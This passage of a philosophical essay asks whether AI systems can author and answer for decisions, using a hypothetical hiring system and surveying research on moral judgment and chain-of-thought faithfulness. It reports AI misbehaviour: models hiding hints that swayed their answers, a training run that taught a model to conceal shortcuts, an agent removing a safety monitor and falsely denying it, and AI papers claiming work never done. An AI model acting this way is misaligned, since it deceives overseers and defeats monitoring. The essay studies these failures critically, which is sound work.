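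Zeiser comes closer to Walton. On his account, a recruiter who relies on a tool owns the result only to the extent that she has endorsed the values built into the tool. Even if those values happen to match her own, she needs insight into what the tool rewards. Zeiser discusses three ways of protecting ownership. The tool can be transparent enough for her to endorse its values, she can adjust it to match her own, or it can supply only information and leave the value judgments to her. He has doubts about the last option because even a system that only classifies has values built into it through its developers' decisions about what to measure, how to collect the data and whether to aim for some standard of fairness.

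One of Zeiser's medical examples contrasts with the physician's note. Some systems predict which treatment other doctors would have chosen for a patient with breast cancer and present the probabilities as recommendations. This turns the question of what doctors ought to do into a statistical question about what they have done. A clinician may learn that most of her colleagues would operate, but not what they thought justified surgery, so she has no value-judgment to endorse.

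Walton objects that being *able* to endorse a frame is a standing condition, like being able to swim, whereas authoring one is something a person does. This is a fair point about a recruiter who could have examined the tool and never did. But Zeiser also writes of values that the decision-maker has not endorsed, which suggests he has in mind an act as well as an ability. If his recruiter Susan studies how the tool weighs experience against education, decides that the weighting suits the job and goes ahead, she has both endorsed the tool's values and adopted them in Walton's sense. If she resets the weights herself, she has done more than adopt its values. The two accounts differ only when the decision-maker could endorse the values but doesn't, and in that case Walton's gives the better verdict.

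### Is the requirement neutral about the author?

Walton claims that his requirement does not depend on who can meet it. Present systems need a human or institutional author, but a sufficiently capable future system might not. If he is right, his account is unusually useful for asking whether a machine could be an author, because it leaves the answer open.

However, he also appears to take the claim back. He writes that a system's purpose is a choice "that the system itself cannot make", and that standards must come from humans or institutions and stay outside the model. In a companion working paper, *Building Answerable AI* (2026), he recommends automating everything between the five points but says the points themselves should never be autonomous. If he means this to apply to all possible systems, he has reintroduced a requirement on the author.

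Walton offers little argument that a system cannot choose its ends. He shows that picking a target such as productivity or length of stay involves a value choice, and that calling it a technical matter hides the choice. It follows that somebody has to choose, but ruling out machines would take a further premise. The closest he comes to one is a claim about current models. People can argue a model into a different answer, as they can a person, but according to Walton there is no one there to ask why it held the old one. When a search returns nothing, the model's next output changes, but nobody has to explain the mistake. Walton limits these claims to systems "as built", so they don't rule out later systems.

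His remark about autonomy has a similarly mild reading. The companion paper says that an *answerable party* must hold each of the five points. On this reading, a machine would be such a party if and only if it could answer, and Walton is consistent. But he is neutral only about what an author is made of. His definition does not mention human beings, but it does mention answerable judgment, so an author must be able to do everything that being answerable requires.

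Walton's separate argument about standards does not depend on how today's systems work. He says that if a model were the source of the standard for its own output, the same system would both produce the work and certify it. This circularity is a real problem, but it can arise with people too. A recruiter who defined merit as "the sort of person I hire" could never make a bad hire by that standard. For the same reason, scientists do not referee their own papers and companies do not audit their own accounts. We take this as a reason not to let people be the only judges of their own work, but nobody thinks it shows that people cannot set standards.

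Setting a standard and certifying work against it are also separate acts. A carpenter can decide that her joints must fit to within half a millimetre and then hand the gauge to someone else. She set the standard herself, but it is not circular, because she fixed it in advance and the joint can fail. The second firm's system could likewise write down, before it reads any applications, that a good hire makes colleagues better at the job, and the firm could ask those colleagues a year later whether the hire had done so. Even Walton's physician relies on standards that physicians set for physicians, and that arrangement stays honest because different doctors write the notes, read them and complain about them. The circularity argument therefore rules out self-certification by a person or a machine, but not standards set by a machine.

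There is good evidence that today's models would be poor at certifying themselves. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce the models' bias towards their own work and could make it worse. A model with this bias could approve work that should be rejected, and models' work often falls short. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

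People also favour their own work, and the usual remedy is to ask someone else, such as a second doctor with different training and blind spots. This is harder with AI systems, because a second copy of a model has the same blind spots as the first, and a related model may share many of them. Epoch used an outside standard, the one it applies to its own employees. Shared blind spots are a strong practical reason for people or institutions to check what current systems produce, but a weaker reason to think that a machine could never set the standard. A model might judge its own essays badly and still propose a sensible hiring criterion that others then apply.

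### What a machine would have to do

To author the ends, a machine would have to notice where its instructions leave a value choice open, compare the options and settle on one. It would not have to invent its purpose from nothing, since the physician did not either. The instruction "Staff the department" does not specify what makes a good colleague, and the second firm's system notices this and chooses an answer.

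Some research agents already work under a similar division of labour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 AI agents that did research for 12 weeks. People set the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. Only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. A study can have an author without being novel, so this low novelty does not mean that the agents failed to choose. But the clustering would be expected if training had given them a default that they never treated as a choice.

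For standards, the machine would have to fix its criterion before seeing the work to be judged, in terms that others can apply. A written criterion would not cover everything. In his companion paper, Walton distinguishes a standard in a file, which a party can own and revise, from tendencies that emerge from training, such as which evidence a system picks up when a question is worded a certain way. He thinks people can test and expose such tendencies but cannot own them in the same way. The second firm's system might sincerely record that it values helpful colleagues and also favor confident prose. It would need to search for such habits and defend or correct them, a task that human recruiters also have and often neglect.

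Current systems look weakest at verifying their own work. In a Carnegie Mellon test that Inc. Russia reported in November 2026, nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems. Of the 135 resulting papers, about 114 failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because the systems described things they had not done. Weak self-checking was among the most common faults. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, but it was also a contestant and produced the most papers without violations. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality in only about two-thirds of cases. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a smaller example, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models.

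Agents do better when they check their work against something other than more text. The research agents in the 12-week study founded their own journal, and running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the papers. A hiring system has no code to run, so it would have to compare its impressions with references, work samples and how new hires perform. It would never see how the people it rejected would have performed. To author the verification, it would have to recognise that gap and look for a way round it, perhaps by hiring a few people it was unsure about.

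Acceptance requires a real opportunity to refuse. If a system sends every rejection it drafts, no acceptance takes place and the draft becomes the act. Walton's example is a coding-agent setting that developers call "YOLO mode", in which the software runs whatever commands it proposes without asking anyone. This setting removes the human decision without replacing it with a machine's. To author an acceptance, a machine would have to treat its draft as a proposal, check it against the criterion and sometimes discard it. Where several agents share the work, the one that sends the rejection would also need to receive any doubts the interviewing agent had recorded. Otherwise it would be in the position of Hill's executive.

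Finally, the machine would have to answer for the result. The research agents regularly corrected their own claims in public, and one withdrew its headline result at once because it thought the correction should not wait until the end of the project. The second firm's system does more by reopening the earlier rejections. But Walton also counts effects a party could have foreseen. To author the final form, the system would therefore have to answer for the unfairness to people who had worked alone, which it could have looked for before an applicant pointed it out.

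## Whether an AI system can decide for reasons

To author its decisions, the second firm's hiring system would have to choose candidates *for* the reasons it records, rather than just choose them and also list reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most influential account of this difference in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about human responsibility. They argue that responsibility for an action requires *guidance control*, which means that the process that produced the action was the person's own and was responsive to reasons. Whether a process is someone's own depends partly on its history, which is a separate matter.

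Fischer and Ravizza focus on the process behind a choice because of an example by Harry Frankfurt, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because the process he actually used could have responded to a good reason not to do it. The same could be true of a machine. Suppose the firm has hidden an override in the hiring system that forces an offer to the owner's nephew if the system turns him down. If the system picks the nephew on his merits, the override never runs, and the process behind the choice may still have been responsive to reasons.

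Responsiveness combines *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, with *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. A recruiter who notices that a reference is forged but hires the applicant anyway, because she wants to go home, has been receptive without reacting. A *strong* standard would require people to act on every sufficient reason, which would excuse anyone who is weak-willed. A *weak* standard would require only one possible situation in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza adopt a *moderate* standard, under which the person's receptivity must form an understandable pattern but she need not react to every reason she sees. A recruiter who would reject an applicant for one fake qualification but not for two does not understand how reasons fit together.

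The pattern must also include some moral reasons. A hiring system might respond to every fact about productivity and none about fairness. It could staff departments very well, but Fischer and Ravizza would not count it as morally responsible.

### An invented test

Suppose the firm wants to know whether its system responds to reasons. (The numbers are invented.) It prepares 100 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical, except that in one a former manager confirms that the applicant trained two struggling colleagues. It prepares another 100 pairs that differ only in the name of the applicant's street. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the firm also submits each of 100 unaltered applications twice.

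| What differed | Decisions that changed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| The street name | 7 |
| The manager's confirmation | 62 |

The result for street names is no evidence of bias, because chance could easily explain the difference between five changes and seven. Without the repeated applications, the firm might have attributed all seven changes to the street name. But a test this small could miss a bias that affects one applicant in a hundred.

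The 62 changes show that the system's decisions depend on the manager's confirmation, since nothing else in the applications differed. But the ideal number of changes is not 100, because some applicants lack a licence that the job requires and should be rejected even with a good reference. Suppose experienced recruiters had judged beforehand that the confirmation should tip the decision in 65 of the pairs, and only 50 of the system's changes fall among those 65. Then the system missed 15 cases and changed 12 decisions that it should have left alone.

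The misses could be failures of receptivity or of reactivity. To tell which, the firm could ask the system to list the considerations that bear on each application. If the confirmation appears on the lists for most of the 15 missed cases, the system seems to have noticed the reason without acting on it. This assumes that the lists match what the system took into account, which needs to be investigated separately.

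A spreadsheet formula might do just as well. If it awarded ten points to any reference containing the word "trained", it would ignore every street name and change many decisions in the relevant pairs. So the rates show that a decision depends on a fact, but not that the system treated the fact as a reason. Harder cases would separate the formula from a system that responded to reasons. The formula would also reward a reference saying that the applicant "trained nobody and resented being asked". A system that responded to reasons should treat that reference differently, and should also give less weight to praise from the applicant's husband.

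### What experiments on moral judgment have found

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) ran tests with a similar design on moral judgment in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then repeated the question after adding irrelevant details, unrelated emotional stories or old chat histories. The models often listed more or fewer features, but the content stayed much the same. A model's lists for the clean and noisy cases had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical in meaning. Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. A much weaker model fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

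This result is more favourable than the one some of the same researchers reached in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which also tested whether models could find the relevant features among irrelevant ones. But this result covers only half of what the invented test covers, because the researchers never changed a relevant fact. It also concerns only receptivity, since the models listed considerations without having to decide anything. Kilov and colleagues caution that a model could score well by giving generic answers, although their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this.

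Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the morally relevant context of 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to free hostages. Some versions spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, the family versions shifted judgments most, by about 12 points, whereas most models responded more to the explicit consequences.

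It is less clear that the models were responding to *reasons*. Replacing a stranger with a relative changes the facts, but spelling out a harm that the original story already implied mainly changes the emphasis. A judge who had understood the original story would have little reason to change their judgment after such a rewording. People also changed their judgments, so this is not unique to machines.

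*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides the least encouraging evidence. The study gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and collected 129,156 judgments on altered versions. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This resembles the result for street names, because the models' verdicts varied in 4% to 13% of cases even without edits. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The format of the task had the largest effect. Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three formats that differed in where the instructions appeared and whether the model had to give an explanation before its verdict.

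Some of these changes may be defensible. A careful judge might trust a first-person story less because it comes from an interested party. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) similarly warns that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. But no sensible view of blame makes it depend on where the instructions appear. The four models were older, such as GPT-4.1, and the instability was concentrated in ambiguous cases. Presentation still has an effect in newer work. In *ABHBench* (2026), which casts models as an android facing dilemmas from a video game, 75% of the models behaved significantly differently depending on whether the same dilemma came as text alone or with other media.

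Training a model to give steadier verdicts does not necessarily improve its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments made its verdicts more stable, but it also made the model worse at identifying the morals of fables and more willing to accept a user's framing of a conflict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), by contrast, reports that models withstood critical questions about their moral reasoning but could not keep their verdicts coherent when they had to act.

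A model might also just imitate the moral reasoning in its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses it to distinguish giving acceptable answers from being able to give them for appropriate reasons. Examining a model's internal activity can help a little in telling the two apart. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) identifies two separate patterns of internal activity in three small models. One tracks whether a piece of moral reasoning appeals to rules or to consequences, and the other tracks whether the verdict is favourable. Altering the first pattern changed the models' behaviour, so it is more than a by-product. But it could still be a more elaborate version of the spreadsheet's ten points, so the result doesn't establish that the models decide for reasons.

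### A formal definition of responsibility

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) proposes a precise definition of responsibility that engineers could build into a machine. He uses causal models, sets of equations that show how each event depends on others. Under this definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent's beliefs met a certain condition.

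For the causal condition, Beckers counts an action as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that sufficed for the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such steps. He also requires that some alternative action would not have produced the outcome by the same route. An action can therefore be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it. If two assassins shoot a man through the heart at the same moment, each kills him, although either shot alone would have been enough.

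The condition about belief uses the agent's own probabilities. Write Pr(*o* | *a*) for how likely the agent thinks outcome *o* is if it does *a*. The condition holds if the agent had an alternative *b* for which one of these is true:

1. Pr(*o* | *a*) > Pr(*o* | *b*)
2. Pr(*o* | *a*) = Pr(*o* | *b*), and the agent thought *a* more likely than *b* to *cause* the outcome.

The first clause covers an agent who knowingly made the outcome more likely. The second covers cases like a firing squad, where each member is certain that the prisoner will die whatever he does. None of them raises the probability of death, but each could have avoided being a cause of it. Without the second clause, nobody would be responsible for the death.

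Suppose the hiring system estimates that a capable applicant who has worked alone has a 30% chance of being unfairly rejected under its criterion and a 10% chance under another. If it adopts the first criterion and this causes the applicant's rejection, the system is responsible on Beckers's definition. Beckers also defines a *degree* of responsibility, which starts from the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and can add a weighted term for any increase in the chance of causing the outcome.

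This exactness creates a problem. If the system had never considered people who work alone, it might have assigned the same probabilities to both criteria and escaped responsibility. Beckers introduces the condition in terms of what an agent *should* have been able to foresee, but his formula uses what the agent did believe. A careless system could therefore be held less responsible than a careful one. Walton's account of authorship handles this case better because it covers foreseeable effects.

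Beckers also assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program, and that it has beliefs that the probabilities describe. He makes these assumptions to keep the notion of agency minimal. We can therefore use the definition to determine which outcomes an agent is responsible for, but not whether the hiring system is an agent that decides for reasons.

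Later formal work has mostly dealt with groups. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) cites Beckers, and *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies causal models to people and AI systems working together. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines a group decision procedure as having no "epistemic gap" if, whatever the outcome, at least one member is responsible for it given what that member could know. A hiring firm could use such a test to check its procedures, but it would first have to settle which participants are agents.

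### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that current AI systems are not agents of the required kind. His target is the *transformer*, the design behind most large language models. He argues from four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, meaning that the agent's actions express commitments it can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
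3. Such agency is the form of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.

He concludes that transformers are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. The conclusion follows without the third premise, so a critic can leave free will aside.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a lie, which expresses a commitment, with hurting someone during an epileptic seizure, which does not. The contrast is persuasive, but many cases fall between the two. Smith holds people answerable for things they fail to notice, and someone who forgets a friend's birthday has not obviously committed herself to anything. The premise is easier to defend if "commitment" includes the evaluative judgments Smith has in mind, but then a machine would need less to satisfy it.

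The second premise depends on a distinction between two kinds of *intentionality*, the philosophers' term for the way a thought is about something. If a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is broken rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet calls the person's intentionality *intrinsic* and the thermometer's *derived*. *Self-attributed action* means taking an action as one's own.

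Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, is just as sceptical about language models but rejects this account of commitment. For him, a commitment is a standing within a practice in which others can challenge and sanction the party that made it. No test of a machine's abilities could show that it has this standing, though he leaves open whether future institutions could grant it. If he is right, Keshet is wrong to look for commitment inside the machine. But a firm could not make its coffee machine answerable by setting up a complaints procedure for it, so a machine would need some abilities as well as standing.

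Keshet's case depends mostly on the fourth premise. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, roughly a word or part of one, and software then usually samples one at random. Keshet is right that this randomness is not choice, but it does not count against choice either, since the same model can produce answers without it if the software is set to always take the most probable token.

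Keshet also writes that "Sampling is not used during training". This is true of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict existing text, but not of the reinforcement learning that developers use later. In that stage, the model samples its own answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns from the results of its own outputs, but this does not show that it learns to respond to good reasons. Sekatskaya, who defends machine agency, points out in *Against Coercion* (2026) that human raters often reward confidence and attractive formatting.

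Keshet adds that models trained on text have no contact with the things their words refer to, and that images and sound have so far helped only a little. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its moves changed when researchers altered that representation. Freire and colleagues do not think this amounts to knowledge in the human sense. The experiment does show that a system can learn to predict sequences by modelling what produces them, so we cannot infer what happens inside a system from the fact that it only predicts the next token.

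*Functionalists* go further, holding that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful *to it*. But functionalists care about the roles of internal states, and two systems can give the same answers by very different means. To answer them, Keshet would have to show that no internal organisation could be enough. He says that intrinsic intentionality might have a physical basis, so he needs to explain what a brain has that a transformer could not have.

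His argument about self-attribution is stronger. A model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises and later generate a justification for breaking one, and he says it has no capacity to reconcile the two. This is partly an empirical claim, and the experiments on unstable verdicts support it for some current models. But the second firm's system, as described, does return to its earlier rejections and correct them.

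*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a related argument against all systems that work by optimisation. It compares them to a recording of courtroom testimony, which may contain the same words as a witness's testimony but has no duty to be truthful. Unlike a recording, however, a language model can respond to cross-examination. The paper usefully predicts that these systems will stop resembling agents in new situations, under hostile pressure and when aims conflict. If later systems stopped failing under these conditions, the argument would rest on the analogy alone.

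### Present systems and possible ones

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) is sceptical about existing systems but does not rule out later ones. She distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, whom others can also hold responsible. If the hiring system were only a deontic agent, it could wrong the applicant by rejecting him unfairly without being responsible for it. Many accounts rule this out because they treat the ability to do wrong as inseparable from responsibility for it. Semler thinks the distinction helps to identify real responsibility gaps.

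Semler argues that existing systems are not agents of either kind. In her view, they cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states, and they lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. She does not think a machine would need consciousness to acquire these capacities. Models have changed a good deal since she submitted the thesis in January 2025, so her conclusion about existing systems needs rechecking even if her criteria are right.

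Part of her case concerns the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Freire and colleagues present the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the program is really like. Dennett went further and held that a system really does have beliefs if the strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. Semler argues that current systems lack mental states even on interpretive views like this. Verdicts that change with the layout of the question would count against these systems having beliefs, because it is hard to say what such a system believes about blame.

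Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders avoided the question of mental states in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change its own rules in response to experience. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. The hiring system could easily qualify. But Floridi and Sanders distinguish being the source of a harm from being responsible for it, so their moral agents need not be able to justify anything. Their category is closer to Semler's deontic agent, but much easier to qualify for.

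More recent defenders set stricter requirements. In *Can AI Systems Have Free Will?* (2025), Christian List proposes three (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's actions) and argues that a machine could in principle meet them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2025), Frank Martela argues that some agents built on language models already have free will in a functional sense. One of his examples is Voyager, which sets its own goals in the game Minecraft. But choosing what to build in Minecraft does not require sensitivity to moral reasons, so this kind of freedom alone would not meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard.

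Sekatskaya applies that standard more directly, arguing that current models are already *weakly* reasons-responsive because their instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless often conflict and no fixed rule can resolve every conflict. Someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel faces a similar conflict between honesty and kindness. She also cites evidence that models handle complex problems in an internal workspace before they produce any text. She suggests that a system able to respond to its users' reasons could also respond to its own. That does not necessarily follow, since an interpreter can follow both sides of a negotiation without having a stake in it.

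Even if Sekatskaya is right about current models, weak responsiveness is not enough for responsibility on Fischer and Ravizza's account. Their moderate standard requires a system to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. The models that Kilov and colleagues tested showed part of such a pattern when they picked out the same moral features despite the noise. The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested fell short of the standard whenever a change of format changed their verdict on the same facts. A hiring system with that weakness might accept the sick applicant's objection in a letter but reject the same objection typed into a form.

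## Whether a system's stated reasons are its real ones

The hypothetical test of the hiring system relied on the system's own lists of considerations, which may not match what it took into account. The same doubt applies to the reasons it records for each rejection and to what it tells applicants on appeal. A *faithful explanation* is a stated reason that actually shaped the decision. An explanation can be fluent, sensible and even true of the applicant without being faithful.

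Suppose a rejected applicant asks the system why it turned him down. It might reply that his two-year career gap lowered his score, because few of the past hires in its training data had gaps. This is a causal explanation, which may be true but does not justify the rejection. The system might instead reply that the team needs somebody who can train two new colleagues and that nothing in his application suggests he has trained anyone. If that consideration settled the matter, the system has given the reason it acted on. But it could give the same reply, word for word, if it had rejected him over the gap and came up with the training justification afterwards.

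On Smith's account, answerability is a demand to defend the judgment that a decision reflects, so defending some other judgment does not meet it. A causal explanation doesn't meet it either, but it can show the applicant what to ask next. If he learns that he was rejected because of the gap, he can ask why a gap should count against anyone. The system could then defend or disavow the penalty, which is all Hubbs asks for. It could not do either while the whole conversation was about training.

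### Whether only the justification matters

Some will think this asks too much. A judge may know within a minute how she will rule and then spend a week finding the legal argument. If the argument is sound, a higher court will uphold the ruling without asking how she first reached it. On this view, only the quality of a justification matters, not its origin, so a machine that wrote excellent justifications would lack nothing important.

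A decision can be right even if the party that made it had bad reasons. But the judge also tested her ruling when she spent a week looking for an argument to support it. If she had found no good argument, she would, one hopes, have changed the ruling, so the argument shaped her decision even though she found it afterward. A system that could have written an equally good justification for the opposite ruling has not tested its decision in this way.

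The applicant also needs to know the real reason. If the letter gives his lack of experience in training people as the reason, he may spend a year getting that experience, and the system may then reject him again because of the gap. If the gap decides many rejections but each letter gives a different respectable reason, nobody who reads the letters one at a time will find out. The quality of a justification may settle whether the outcome was right, but other people need to know the actual reasons to correct whoever is deciding.

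A justification that a system constructs after a decision can become a real reason for later ones. Suppose the system adopts the remark about training as its standard, applies it in the next round, and reopens old rejections that conflict with it. The standard would then determine its decisions, but the system would still owe the applicant a true account of the original decision.

### Measuring faithfulness with hints

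Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether this text includes what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The *faithfulness rate* is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

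In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and five kinds of written hint. The results allow a short calculation:

- 12 models × 498 questions × 5 hints = 29,880 answers given with a hint.
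- In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the hinted option. 10,276 ÷ 29,880 = 34.4%, the influence rate.
- In 7,161 of those, the reasoning acknowledged the hint. 7,161 ÷ 10,276 = 69.7%, the faithfulness rate.
- That leaves 3,115 answers in which the hint worked silently. They make up 30.3% of the influenced answers and 10.4% of all the answers given with a hint.

A firm would want both of the last two percentages. A planted influence would go unreported one time in ten overall, but the explanation would omit it in three in ten of the cases where it had changed something.

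The rise from 25% and 39% to almost 70% does not show that models became more candid. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its rate was 74.8% in Young's. Young thinks the difference probably reflects more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possibly updates to the model. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained almost none of the variation. Models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those based on the model supposedly having chosen the same option before. The equivalent in hiring would be a system that rejects an applicant partly because it rejected him last year, without disclosing that reason.

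Counting acknowledgments also takes judgment. The 69.7% figure comes from a language model that read each chain of thought and decided whether the answer depended on the hint. Young's other method searched for telltale words, sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, and produced 82.6%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%, respectively. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but it often did not present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

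Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a rougher keyword count. On average, the hint appeared in 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the answers. The models were prompted only to choose an option, so it is not very surprising that short answers left out the hint. But a rejected applicant would normally receive only the letter, not the reasoning that preceded it.

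### Incomplete explanations and false ones

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. In three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the answers influenced by the hint as unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the written reasoning for these answers with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to the answers that changed, although it never mentioned the hint.

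They also sampled the same answers repeatedly. If models omit the hint only for brevity, some of the attempts should mention it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting, further attempts made little difference. Even a model with a 90% chance over 16 attempts may omit the hint from most of its answers, which matters because an applicant gets only one letter. A model that mentions the hint in one answer out of eight has a chance of 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, about 88%, of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts.

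Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not show that the rest of the stated reasoning had no effect on the answer. But some omissions are worse for answerability than others. In a hint test, the omitted hint is what changed the answer, since the model chose another option without it. A rejection letter can omit many minor considerations and still be honest, but if it omits the reason the applicant was rejected, he cannot ask anybody to defend that reason.

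### What training does to explanations

If the firm penalised its system whenever the written reasoning mentioned a career gap, the mentions would probably disappear, but the system might still reject applicants because of the gaps. Google described a training run with this pattern in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. Vocabulary associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the mentions stayed roughly constant,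 which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's policy of not training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. A hiring firm that wanted honest records would need a similar rule, and it would have to put up with reading some reasons it did not like.

Training can also make explanations more candid. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to state when a hint had influenced it, then trained it further on tasks that rewarded following new kinds of hints. Afterwards, it acknowledged the hints' influence up to 94% of the time, and only 6% of its responses exploited a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88% when the first stage was omitted. The model may have learned to report what influenced it, or it may have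 learned to report influence whenever a hint is present. Researchers could test which by measuring how often it reports being influenced by a hint that made no difference to its answer.

Written reasoning may also become less useful because, as thezvi notes, models are getting better at solving problems without it.

OpenAI disclosed a simpler failure in October 2026. One of its agents, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed a monitoring component while migrating a program. When a user asked about this, the agent replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. This was a false statement about *what* the agent had done, so it could be checked against the code. An applicant who is told "I did not consider your career gap" has no comparable record to check.

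It is hard to say whether the agent lied. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) recounts that the agent had considered whether to keep such safeguards and had taken a routine instruction as permission to weaken them. That makes ignorance less likely, but the agent could have produced a plausible reply without consulting any record of what it had done. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI has not settled whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. The first firm's recruiter could at least say whether she had meant to mislead anyone, and people who had known her for years could judge her reply by what they knew of her.

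### Whether a model can report its own states

Even a system with no tendency to mislead would give wrong reasons if it had no access to the right ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four conditions, from a definition by the researcher Lindsey, for a report to count as *introspective*:

1. The report describes the model's internal state correctly.
2. It depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
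3. The dependence stays inside the model. Reading back its own earlier output and guessing does not count.
4. The model has some internal representation *of* the state before it puts the state into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to do so meets only the first condition.

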